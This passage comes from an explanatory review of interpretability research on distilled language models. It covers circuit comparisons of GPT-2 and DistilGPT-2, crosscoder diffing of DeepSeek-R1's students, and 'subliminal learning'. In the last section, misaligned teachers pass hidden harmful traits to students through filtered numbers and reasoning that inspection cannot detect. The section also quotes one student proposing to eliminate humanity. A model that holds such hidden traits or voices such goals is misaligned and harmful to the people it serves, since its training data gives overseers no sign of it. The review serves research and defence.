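As before, the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Because CKA compares relations between texts, it doesn't require matching units in one model to units in the other.

For layers with a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. If three texts produce activations of −1, 0 and 1 in the teacher and −1, 1 and 0 in the student, the score is 0.25. If the student's activations are 2, 0 and −2, the score is 1, because a change of scale or sign doesn't alter which texts have similar activations. A high score doesn't show that either model uses the shared information to produce its answer.

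Direct logit attribution measures what each component adds directly to the answer. Every head and MLP adds a list of numbers to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. This computation is linear apart from a rescaling step, which the investigator holds fixed, so the investigator can split each logit into one contribution per component. For example, if the prompt is "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", one head might account for 2.5 of the difference, another for 1 and a third for −0.5. The method misses indirect effects, so a head that only supplies information to later heads can score near zero even if the answer depends on it.

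Activation patching tests for such causal effects. The investigator runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, for example one with different names. During the second run, the saved activations of one head replace the head's own:

Recovery = (patched result − corrupted result) / (clean result − corrupted result)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching one head, the recovery is 0.5, so the head carries information that matters to the answer. Ablation, a related test, removes a component by replacing its activations with an average, so they no longer depend on the prompt.

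### How the two models continue a sequence of numbers

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, gave both models 100 number sequences to continue. They measured how far the logit for the correct next number exceeded the logit for the last number in the prompt. The average difference was 9.96 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student. They ablated components one after another and kept those whose removal lowered the difference below 80% of its original value. They then inspected the attention patterns of the remaining heads to work out their roles.

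The student's circuit was much smaller, but three main steps appeared in both models. One head detects the numbers, another moves information about them to the end of the prompt, and a "successor" head attends to the last number, probably to help compute the next one. The table shows how much of the logit difference each model lost when Haskins and Adams ablated each head.

| Role | Teacher head | Loss | Student head | Loss |
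|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | L1H5 | 28% | None found | – |
| Detects numbers | L4H4 | 33% | L2H4 | 88% |
| Moves numbers to the end | L7H11 | 42% | L3H11 | 73% |
| Finds the successor | L9H1 | 35% | L4H1 | 78% |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on single heads and lacks backups. The percentages exaggerate this contrast because the student started with a smaller logit difference. Ablating the number detector reduced the difference by about 3.3 logits in each model, and ablating either of the other two heads reduced it more in the teacher than in the student. The student does have a smaller margin, since these ablations left it with a difference of 1.0 or less, compared with at least 5.8 for the teacher. They expect this to make the student fail more often on unusual inputs, but their tests removed components and did not change the inputs.

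Haskins and Adams compared the MLPs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The student's MLP 4 resembled the teacher's MLP 9 (0.63) and MLP 10 (0.69), and the correct number began to emerge at these layers in both models. They conclude that the student merged the two teacher MLPs into one. This is plausible, but they don't report how similar the two teacher MLPs are to each other. If the two are very similar, a student MLP that resembled one would also resemble the other.

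They found no counterpart in the student for the teacher's MLP 8, which pushed slightly towards repeating the last number. Removing it raised the teacher's logit difference by 0.146. They suggest that distillation filtered out this unhelpful behaviour. The last MLPs of the two models had similar activations for every token except the first, where the similarity was −0.30.

### An alignment score that can miss a failure

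Haskins and Adams also wanted a way to compare circuits without inspecting each head. They measured every component's influence by ablation and divided it by the largest influence in the same model. Then they matched components with similar activations and computed:

Alignment = average over matched pairs of S × (1 − |I_student − I_teacher|)

S is the similarity of a pair's activations, and I is a component's influence, from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the student's activations lowered the score to about 0.2. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.72 on number sequences, compared with 0.94 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2.

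The score was much less informative on another task, indirect object identification, which uses prompts like the one about John and Mary. The average logit difference in favour of the right name was 3.47 for the teacher and −0.23 for the student. The student therefore gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average, yet the alignment score was 0.92. The highest score, 0.94, came from trivia questions that both models failed. Haskins and Adams think the models default to the same general-purpose circuits when they can't answer a question.

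The formula itself could also explain the high score. For example, two models might have 100 matched pairs of components, each pair with a similarity of 0.95, while each model relies on just one component, in a different pair from the other's. The two pairs containing those components would contribute nothing. The other 98 would contribute 0.95 each because neither model uses them, so the alignment would be 0.93. Two models with entirely different circuits could therefore score as high as this teacher and student. Weighting each pair by its influence would reduce the problem.

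### One ability kept and another lost

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the same two models on indirect objects and on "greater than", a task in which a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should be completed with a number above 32. Other researchers had already mapped GPT-2's circuits for both tasks. The new study used 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts for each task.

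| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Indirect object, logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater than, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater than, probability on valid endings | 0.855 | 0.750 |

The indirect-object results agree with those of Haskins and Adams. Guessing between two names would be right 50% of the time, so the student's lower score means it was systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the student may favour whichever name appears more often, but they did not test this. The student's perplexity was about 50% higher than the teacher's on both children's stories and Wikipedia text. A user could not have worked out from either figure which of these two abilities the student had lost.

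In the teacher, GPT-2, "name mover" heads in the last three layers attend to the right name and copy it into the answer. The teacher's layer 9 contributed 2.74 towards the right name, as measured by direct logit attribution, while the best layer in the student, DistilGPT-2, contributed 0.017. Some student heads' attention patterns correlated with those of the teacher's name movers, by up to 0.78, but none of these heads selectively attended to the right name. Haskins and Adams had found a loose match for a name mover in the student, but it attended much more weakly to that name.

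For the greater-than task, the largest contributions came from layer 9 in the teacher and layer 4 in the student. The attention patterns of the teacher's L9H1 and the student's L4H1 had an average correlation of 0.945. Haskins and Adams had identified the same two heads as successor heads, which makes this correspondence the best-supported finding in either study. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also patched two early heads that encode the starting year, with recovery of 0.61 and 0.56 in the teacher and 0.52 and 0.47 in the student. They acknowledge that they did not verify the whole chain from these heads to the answer.

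The researchers conclude that the student "actively remapped" the greater-than circuit into its shallower layers and that circuits survive distillation if they fit within the student's depth. CKA seemed to support this. Similarity was 0.79 between the two models' final layers, but only 0.31 between the student's layer 5 and the teacher's layer 5.

### How much of the likeness came from copying

The head numbers suggest a simpler explanation. The next table lists every pair of heads that Haskins and Adams matched between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The last column gives the teacher head that each student head would have been copied from if Hugging Face had used the same layers as it did for DistilBERT.

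| Role | Matched teacher head | Student head | Starting point, if copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | L4H4 |
| Moves numbers | L7H11 | L3H11 | L7H11 |
| Finds the successor | L9H1 | L4H1 | L9H1 |
| Attends to the previous token | L4H11 | L2H11 | L4H11 |
| Detects a repeated token | L0H1 | L0H5 | L0H5 |
| Finds a name's earlier mention (induction) | L5H5 | L3H10 | L7H10 |
| Copies the right name | L9H9 | L5H2 | L11H2 |

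Four of the seven student heads are exactly where copying would have put them. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because head numbers are arbitrary and training a student to match its teacher's outputs does nothing to preserve them. Two of the other three also fit, since Faumi and Sumanathilaka list L7H10 among the teacher's induction heads and L11H2 among its name movers. DistilGPT-2 therefore very likely started from copies of these six teacher layers.

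This copying changes how to interpret both studies. The greater-than head probably did not move from layer 9 to layer 4 during distillation, because Hugging Face had already copied it there. L1H5 and MLP 8, the two components that Haskins and Adams describe as discarded, are in layers that Hugging Face would have left out. The layer pairs that Faumi and Sumanathilaka list for their higher CKA scores are also the pairs that copying would produce, although their printed formula gives teacher layers 6 and 8 instead of 7 and 9.

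Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention that the student started with copies of every other teacher layer, but they treat all heads from the teacher's layers 6 to 11 as absent. On that basis, the student lacks 19 of the 26 heads they list for the indirect-object circuit. With every other layer copied, 15 of the 26 would have had an exact copy in the student at the start.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's patching has the same problem, because they looked for the early heads under the teacher's numbers. The student's L4H11 would have started as a copy of the teacher's L9H11, not of the teacher's previous-token head, L4H11. Haskins and Adams found an almost identical previous-token head in the student at L2H11. The negligible recovery that Faumi and Sumanathilaka report for the indirect-object task is therefore weak evidence that the student lost the early steps. The student's failure on the task is not in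 doubt, because that result depends only on its answers.

Depth may still explain why one ability survived and the other did not. Both circuits use heads in the teacher's last three layers, but the indirect-object circuit needs more sequential steps. The choice of which layers to copy may also have mattered, because the important greater-than head was in a copied layer, while two of the five listed name movers were in omitted ones. Testing the student's weights before distillation would help separate what copying preserved from what training restored or destroyed.

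### Similar activations, different reliance

In a smaller study of DistilBERT and its teacher, BERT, an early Google model, Haskins and Adams found better evidence that a student can compute its answers differently from its teacher. The last MLPs of the two models had very similar activations on number sequences, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, but ablating this MLP reduced the teacher's logit difference by 77% and the student's by only 5%. The student's last layer had started as a copy of the teacher's, so the student apparently kept the MLP's activations but came to depend on other components. However, both models were poor at the task, with logit differences of 1.17 and 0.49, so small changes produced large percentages.

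A student that reaches the same answers as its teacher through a different circuit may fail on inputs that the teacher handles well. The indirect-object task shows that such failures can go unnoticed in fluent text, but in that task the student's answers also differed from the teacher's. Neither study traced a student's failure on one set of inputs to a different circuit that had produced matching answers on another set. That would be the most useful next experiment, and it would also help researchers who want to train a student towards a chosen circuit.

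This work would be hard to repeat on a modern chatbot. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, and the researchers could start from published circuits for a few narrow tasks, then interpret the student's heads largely by hand. Searching for counterparts of known teacher heads can also miss a circuit the student developed on its own. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that DistilGPT-2 may still handle some indirect objects through a mechanism they did not look for.

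## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: comparing features before and after training

DistilGPT-2 probably started from copies of its teacher's layers, so researchers could look for matching heads in the two models. DeepSeek's distilled models have no such correspondence with their teacher, the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published R1 in January 2025 along with six smaller students, which it had made by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on saved completions.

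*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a training set of 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of the samples and, because those samples were long, more than nine tenths of the tokens. The students went through the set two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

The paper describes the samples as R1's, but according to its appendix, an intermediate version of R1 wrote the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Some of the other 200,000 samples came from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chatbot, so a student's manner in ordinary conversation may come more from V3 than from R1.

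The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH-500 (a broader set of mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
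| Qwen student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but solved only about half as many programming problems. The paper doesn't give scores for the starting models, so readers can't tell how much any student gained. Guo and colleagues state that the students surpass the instruction-tuned versions of those models, but they don't include the comparison.

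R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, and its layers don't correspond to those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A student does have the same architecture as the model it started from, so researchers have mostly compared those two. This is a form of model diffing, which means comparing two related models to find what changed.

### One dictionary for two models

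A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of the units that changed would be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder describes the same activations with a much longer list of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a list of activations x, it computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc x)

x′ = W_dec f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so f contains the strength of each feature, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training lowers the difference between x′ and x while penalizing active features. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

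Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to two models at once, in a note that they labelled preliminary. Their crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same token, a_A and a_B, and computes one shared list of feature strengths. It then reconstructs each model's activations from that list, using a separate set of directions for each model. If d_A and d_B are a feature's direction vectors in the two models, the loss is:

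Loss = |a′_A − a_A|² + |a′_B − a_B|² + Σ f × (|d_A| + |d_B|)

The sum runs over all features. Since every vector adds to the penalty, a feature that helps to reconstruct only one model should end up with a vector near zero in the other. The relative lengths then give a score:

Score = |d_B| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

With the starting model as A and the distilled model as B, a feature with length 1 in A and length 3 in B scores 0.75. A score near 0 means the feature is found only in the starting model, a score near 1 means it is found only in the distilled model, and 0.5 means it is shared. The score compares only lengths, so a feature whose direction changed in training but whose length did not would still count as shared.

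### How a shared feature can look exclusive

The penalty can also produce false differences. Suppose a feature active at strength 1 should add 0.4 to the starting model's activations and 0.6 to the distilled model's. The starting model's part of the loss is (0.4 − w)² + w, where w is the length of the vector, which is lowest when w is 0. The distilled model's part is (0.6 − w)² + w, which is lowest when w is 0.1. The feature therefore scores 1, as if only the distilled model had it, although the true proportion is 0.6.

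*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) names this problem complete shrinkage and describes another, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features for the two models. The loss does not discourage the split. At strength 1, a shared feature with a vector of length 2 in each model incurs a penalty of 4, the same as the total for two exclusive features with one vector of length 2 each.

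The proposed correction, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of text. Two exclusive features then count twice toward the limit, where a shared feature would count once, and nothing pushes short vectors to zero. The study applied both kinds of crosscoder to a base model and its chat-tuned version. The ordinary crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, and those most affected by the two problems were much harder to interpret. BatchTopK's chat-only features showed no such pattern. They included one that responds to requests for harmful instructions and another that responds to false claims by the user.

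Features exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret for other reasons. In another preliminary note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that these features tend to be active often and on unrelated material.

### Reasoning features in R1's students

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students and their starting models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and learned from activations halfway through the network. Half of the 400 million training tokens were R1's reasoning on mathematics, science and code, and half were general text.

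The models before and after training shared most features. GPT-4o mini labelled the 100 features with the highest scores. Some were for self-reflection, often active around the word "wait", and others were for checking a calculation. The 14B student had the highest average score, and Baek and Tegmark infer that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. The starting models could also explain this result. The 1.5B and 7B students began as specialised mathematics models, while the 14B student began as a general model, so it may have had more to learn about mathematics.

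The same difference weakens their geometry result. They tested whether word pairs with the same relation, such as man/woman and king/queen, form parallelograms in the activations. The 14B student fit this pattern better than its starting model on every relation tested, while the 1.5B student fit it worse on most. These results can't establish a trend with size because they come from only three models of two kinds.

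To test whether the features affected the output, Baek and Tegmark chose words typical of four kinds of reasoning, such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "However". They found features that were often active on these words and scored above 0.5. They then set these features to zero and measured the change in the word's logit. The logit fell clearly in the distilled models and hardly changed in the starting models.

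The fall is evidence that the distilled models use these features to produce the words. The contrast with the starting models is weaker evidence. A score above 0.5 means that the feature's vector is longer in the distilled model, so removing the feature necessarily takes less away from the starting model, and almost nothing if the score is near 1. A control that removed equally large random features from each model would have helped.

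Some features at the opposite end of the scale, which seemed exclusive to the starting models, were also active in reasoning passages. Baek and Tegmark think these features respond only to the word "wait", partly because they could not use them to make the starting model correct itself more. But latent decoupling would also put features for the same concept at both ends of the scale, and their crosscoders were trained with the kind of loss that allows this decoupling.

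Baek and Tegmark also steered the distilled models by adding one feature's vector to the activations while the model was writing. With one feature, a model that was asked to calculate 5 − 1 used coins, fingers, apples and a number line, checking its answer repeatedly and at times reaching 1 instead of 4. With another, a model that had worked at length on the sequence 16, 32, 48 gave the next number after a few lines. The length and style of the reasoning changed greatly in these examples, but the effect on its quality is unknown because they report no success rates or accuracy over a set of problems.

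Later work gives mixed support to such features. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, summarise a study in which 2.4% of the features describing a distilled model's change were necessary and sufficient for it to produce hesitation words such as "wait". They also cite evidence that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few cue words even when those words are inserted into ordinary text. A feature that responds to "wait" may therefore represent the word more than a way of reasoning.

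### Comparing what the models write

Anyone reading the output of R1's distilled models could have noticed the rechecking without a crosscoder. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two automated ways of finding differences between models from their text alone. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a claim such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method passes the answers through a separate "reader" model that has a sparse autoencoder, then looks for features that are active more often on one model's text. This method uses the reader's internals, not those of the models being compared, so the study doesn't test whether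 reading answers can replace a crosscoder.

Kempf and colleagues checked each claim on 500 new prompts with a language model as judge:

Frequency = prompts on which the behaviour appears / all prompts

Accuracy = prompts on which the claim names the right model / prompts on which the behaviour appears

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in three comparisons, none of which involved a distilled reasoning model. One comparison involved a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The claim that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts. Only the simpler method showed that the model's answers had become much shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The sparse autoencoder was better at detecting small details. For two versions of a Gemini model, it identified the characters that make up a table, while the simpler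 method showed an increase in tables.

Both methods missed that a Gemma model had been fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. They did detect a real side effect of the training, which was shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption was never stated in the model's answers to these prompts. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

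A crosscoder might have detected such an assumption if it affected the layer and texts the researchers chose. But it would miss changes confined to other layers, and it is hard to tell from features active on single tokens that whole answers have become shorter. Reading the answers of R1's students is an easier way to find out that these models recheck their work. The crosscoder becomes useful when a researcher wants to remove or strengthen that behaviour, or suspects a change that hasn't appeared in any answer.

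### Which changes came from the teacher

Neither method can separate R1's influence from the general effects of training when applied to a student and its starting model. The student practised mathematics and code, it trained on long solutions full of rechecking, and R1 in particular wrote most of those solutions. Any of these could have created a self-reflection feature. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions to imitate, came to use reflective words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as it did at the start of training.

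Comparing R1's student with two control students would separate these causes. Both controls would start from the same model as R1's student and train for as long on the same problems. One would train on short correct solutions, and the other on long solutions by an unrelated reasoning model. Features that appear in all three students would come from training on the subject. Features that appear in both students trained on long solutions, but not in the third, would come from long reasoning. Only features that appear in R1's student alone could be specific to R1.

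DeepSeek trained a partial control by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, the starting model of its 32B student, without using R1's solutions. The control scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student, so distillation worked better than the company's reinforcement learning at that size. But the two models differed in training method as well as in the source of their solutions, and the paper does not list the control among its released models.

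Kim and colleagues come closer, with much smaller students of up to a billion parameters. They blended the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model to make each teacher:

Teacher = (1 − λ) × reasoning model + λ × short-answer model

They used three such pairs of models. In two of them, the reasoning model had been distilled from R1. Within each pair, teachers at six values of λ solved the same mathematics problems, and each student trained on one teacher's solutions. The λ = 1 teacher's student is the short-solution control.

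Kim and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, which freezes a student's weights and trains a small addition to them. Each addition could change a layer's output along only 16 directions. Students of teachers that still reasoned at length shared about 5 to 8 of these directions, while students of short-answer teachers had mostly lost them. The researchers removed the shared directions from the λ = 0 students and counted the remaining hesitation words. The table gives the percentage of these words left, averaged over three students, with the reasoning model in each pair at the top.

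| Removed from the student | R1's 1.5B student | Qwen 3 4B | R1's 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Directions outside the shared ones | 68 | 51 | 118 |
| Strongest parts of the addition | 28 | 6 | 11 |
| Random directions within the addition | 29 | 4 | 24 |

The shared directions clearly matter, but in the Qwen 3 pair, removing random parts of the addition worked almost as well as removing them. The directions in that pair may therefore contain most of what the student learned, with no special link to reasoning. Adding the shared directions to short-solution students at double strength brought back early hesitation words, but those students then rarely finished an answer.

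Long reasoning and long solutions also tend to disappear together. Only the pair with R1's 1.5B student separated them at all. As λ rose from 0 to 0.2, solution length halved, but the teacher kept its separate reasoning section and the students kept about 55% of the shared directions. At the next step in λ, solutions shortened by a similar factor, the reasoning section vanished, and the students kept only 17%. This suggests the directions depend on more than length, but it is a single comparison, and Kim and colleagues chose the measure after seeing other results.

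Distillation had also made the students in this study worse. On a set of mathematics problems, their average accuracy was 26.9% before training and 13.9% after training on the long solutions, partly because many answers reached the length limit. Removing the shared directions raised accuracy to 24.7%. The directions therefore encode a style of reasoning that these students could not use well, and the results may not apply to R1's larger students, which solve hard problems in that style.

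Kim and colleagues mainly compare models within each before-and-after pair, so their results don't show which changes are specific to R1. Their students of the Qwen 3 reasoning model could serve as the other control. These could be compared with students trained on solutions from R1's 1.5B student, with the same starting model and on the problems common to both training sets. This would show how much of the change depends on which model's long solutions a student imitates.

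## A preference for owls passed on through number sequences

R1's students recheck their work, and anyone who had read the solutions they trained on could have predicted that. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where reading the training data would not have helped. A language model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a trait of its teacher from text with no apparent connection to that trait. They announced the result in July 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

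### The experiment and its control

The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to love owls. Cloud and colleagues asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. A typical request in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a replication by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), gives five numbers and asks for up to ten more, each with at most three digits. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining requests and replies, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many wordings.

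According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the *Nature* paper, the student named its teacher's favourite animal over 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal 12% of the time. The control student also trained on machine-written numbers, so neither the format nor the fine-tuning can explain the difference, which must come from how the instruction about owls changed the teacher's numbers.

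The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. It appeared with misaligned teachers too, which give malicious answers. Scientific American reports that Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from one such teacher's sequences, but the student still became more likely to give harmful answers. One student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

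Another version of the experiment used written reasoning about math problems. The misaligned teacher had been trained on insecure code, which earlier research had found can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers kept only its correct solutions and removed any reasoning that seemed misaligned. Students trained on the rest still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This version is closer to real practice than the number lists, since DeepSeek also kept only correct solutions when it prepared R1's training samples.

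### Searching the data for the trait

The filters might have missed some subtle reference to owls. To check, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to identify the traits from the data, but the models couldn't do this reliably. Putting examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could recognise the trait didn't work reliably either. They also read many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits.

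Failing to find references to owls in the numbers is weak evidence that there are none. Changing the student gives stronger evidence. A student based on GPT-4.1 nano learned the preference from numbers generated by a teacher based on the same model, but a student based on Qwen 2.5 did not. If the numbers contained references to owls that models in general could detect, the Qwen student should have learned the preference too.

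The preference must therefore lie in statistical patterns, but these seem to differ between models. When Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order, transfer fell sharply. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports a different result for small models that had not been trained as assistants. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it had used each number at the start of a reply. In tests on two open model families, students of Pythia models kept 40 to 92% of the transfer, while students of OLMo models kept 5 to 36%. In Pythia, a table of number frequencies contains much of the signal, but a reader would see nothing in it that suggests an animal.

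### Why one step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how such transfer is possible. In its simplest form, the student starts from weights that it shares with the teacher's own starting point, and training has since changed the teacher's weights by a small amount D. D is a list with one entry for each weight. For a given input, let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Then:

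teacher's output ≈ student's output + J D

The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the two outputs. The gradient of that loss is −Jᵀ J D, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Training moves the weights against the gradient by a small positive learning rate η:

student's step = η Jᵀ J D

To find out whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply each of its entries by the matching entry of D and add up the products:

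overlap = D · (η Jᵀ J D) = η |J D|²

The overlap is a positive number times a squared length, so it can't be negative. The derivation doesn't depend on what the input or the output means, so this holds for numbers, code and random noise, although the choice of data changes J.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with D = (0.3, 0.1) and J = (2, −1). The teacher's output is higher than the student's by 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.10, −0.05). The second weight moves away from the teacher's value, but the overlap between the step and D is positive, at 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the student's distance from the teacher falls from 0.32 to 0.25.

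This argument only works if the teacher and student start from the same weights. If the student started from other weights, the difference between their outputs would reflect all the ways the two models differ, and the student would have a different Jacobian. The overlap with D could then be positive or negative.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The overlap may be tiny, and it is zero if the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on the training inputs. A preference for owls can therefore pass through numbers only if it alters the numbers at least slightly.

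The result also covers only one small step. After that step, the student has different weights and a different Jacobian, so the guarantee no longer applies in this form. Moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour either. If D was a single small training step towards loving owls, moving along D strengthens that preference at least slightly. But after long training, D also contains everything else the teacher learned, and the student may mostly pick up those other things.

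The theorem also doesn't directly cover the main experiment, because the owl-loving teacher had a special prompt but unchanged weights, so its D is zero. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuned teachers, and the theorem applies directly only to those. Extending it to the owl teacher requires assuming that a prompt acts much like a small change of weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more direct account, in which the student learns a direction in its activations that replaces the prompt.

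### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's other three outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

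The student then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76%. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 without training on one, but it had the teacher's probabilities for "3" on images of other digits. The student in this experiment was trained without any digit images or any outputs that stood for digits.

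The student could succeed because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Training it to match the teacher's three extra outputs moved those layers closer to the teacher's. The weights for the student's digit outputs started out the same as the teacher's and did not change during training, so those outputs could still use the updated hidden layers.

Kitkana and Arora used this network to study training over many steps. They compared the gradient of the student's training with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were aligned on 78% of steps, but only weakly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, which is almost a right angle. To test whether this slight alignment mattered, they removed the part of each step that helped with digits. Digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the teacher's three outputs as well as before, so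 measuring that match alone would not have shown which students had learned to classify digits.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to explain what controls the size of the effect. The number of extra outputs limits how much can pass from teacher to student. Random noise works better than real images as input, because noise affects all the hidden features, while structured images may miss the ones that matter for digits.

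### How much the two models have to share

In their 2025 summary, Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student have the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, an apparent exception, passed traits to each other, but the researchers think both came from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of training. The 2026 press release says more loosely that the effect occurs mainly between copies of the same model.

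Later experiments support the looser version. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student in the digit experiment new random weights, one part at a time. With new hidden layers, the student learned less, but it still learned if it had enough extra outputs to match, and it learned even when its hidden layers had a different design from the teacher's. With new weights for the digit outputs, it did no better than chance. These results suggest that sharing the output weights can be enough, though two networks built separately would not normally share those either. Li, Ying and colleagues, however, call shared initialisation a strict requirement in the same kind of experiment.

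*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested the condition in language models by comparing Pythia models that had the same design but differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. The researchers trained students on teachers' numbers under many settings and counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among those students.

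| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

All four results are statistically significant, so the effect can occur without shared starting weights, but it is far larger between copies of one trained model. In OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights brought no clear advantage over sharing neither the starting weights nor the training text. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, so they may overstate how strong the effect would be in practice.

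Researchers have also reported transfer between model families, though it is usually weak when the data are numbers. It is stronger when the teacher writes prose, but Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often find traces of the preference in such text. Some of this transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from hints that the filters missed.

### Objections to the set-up

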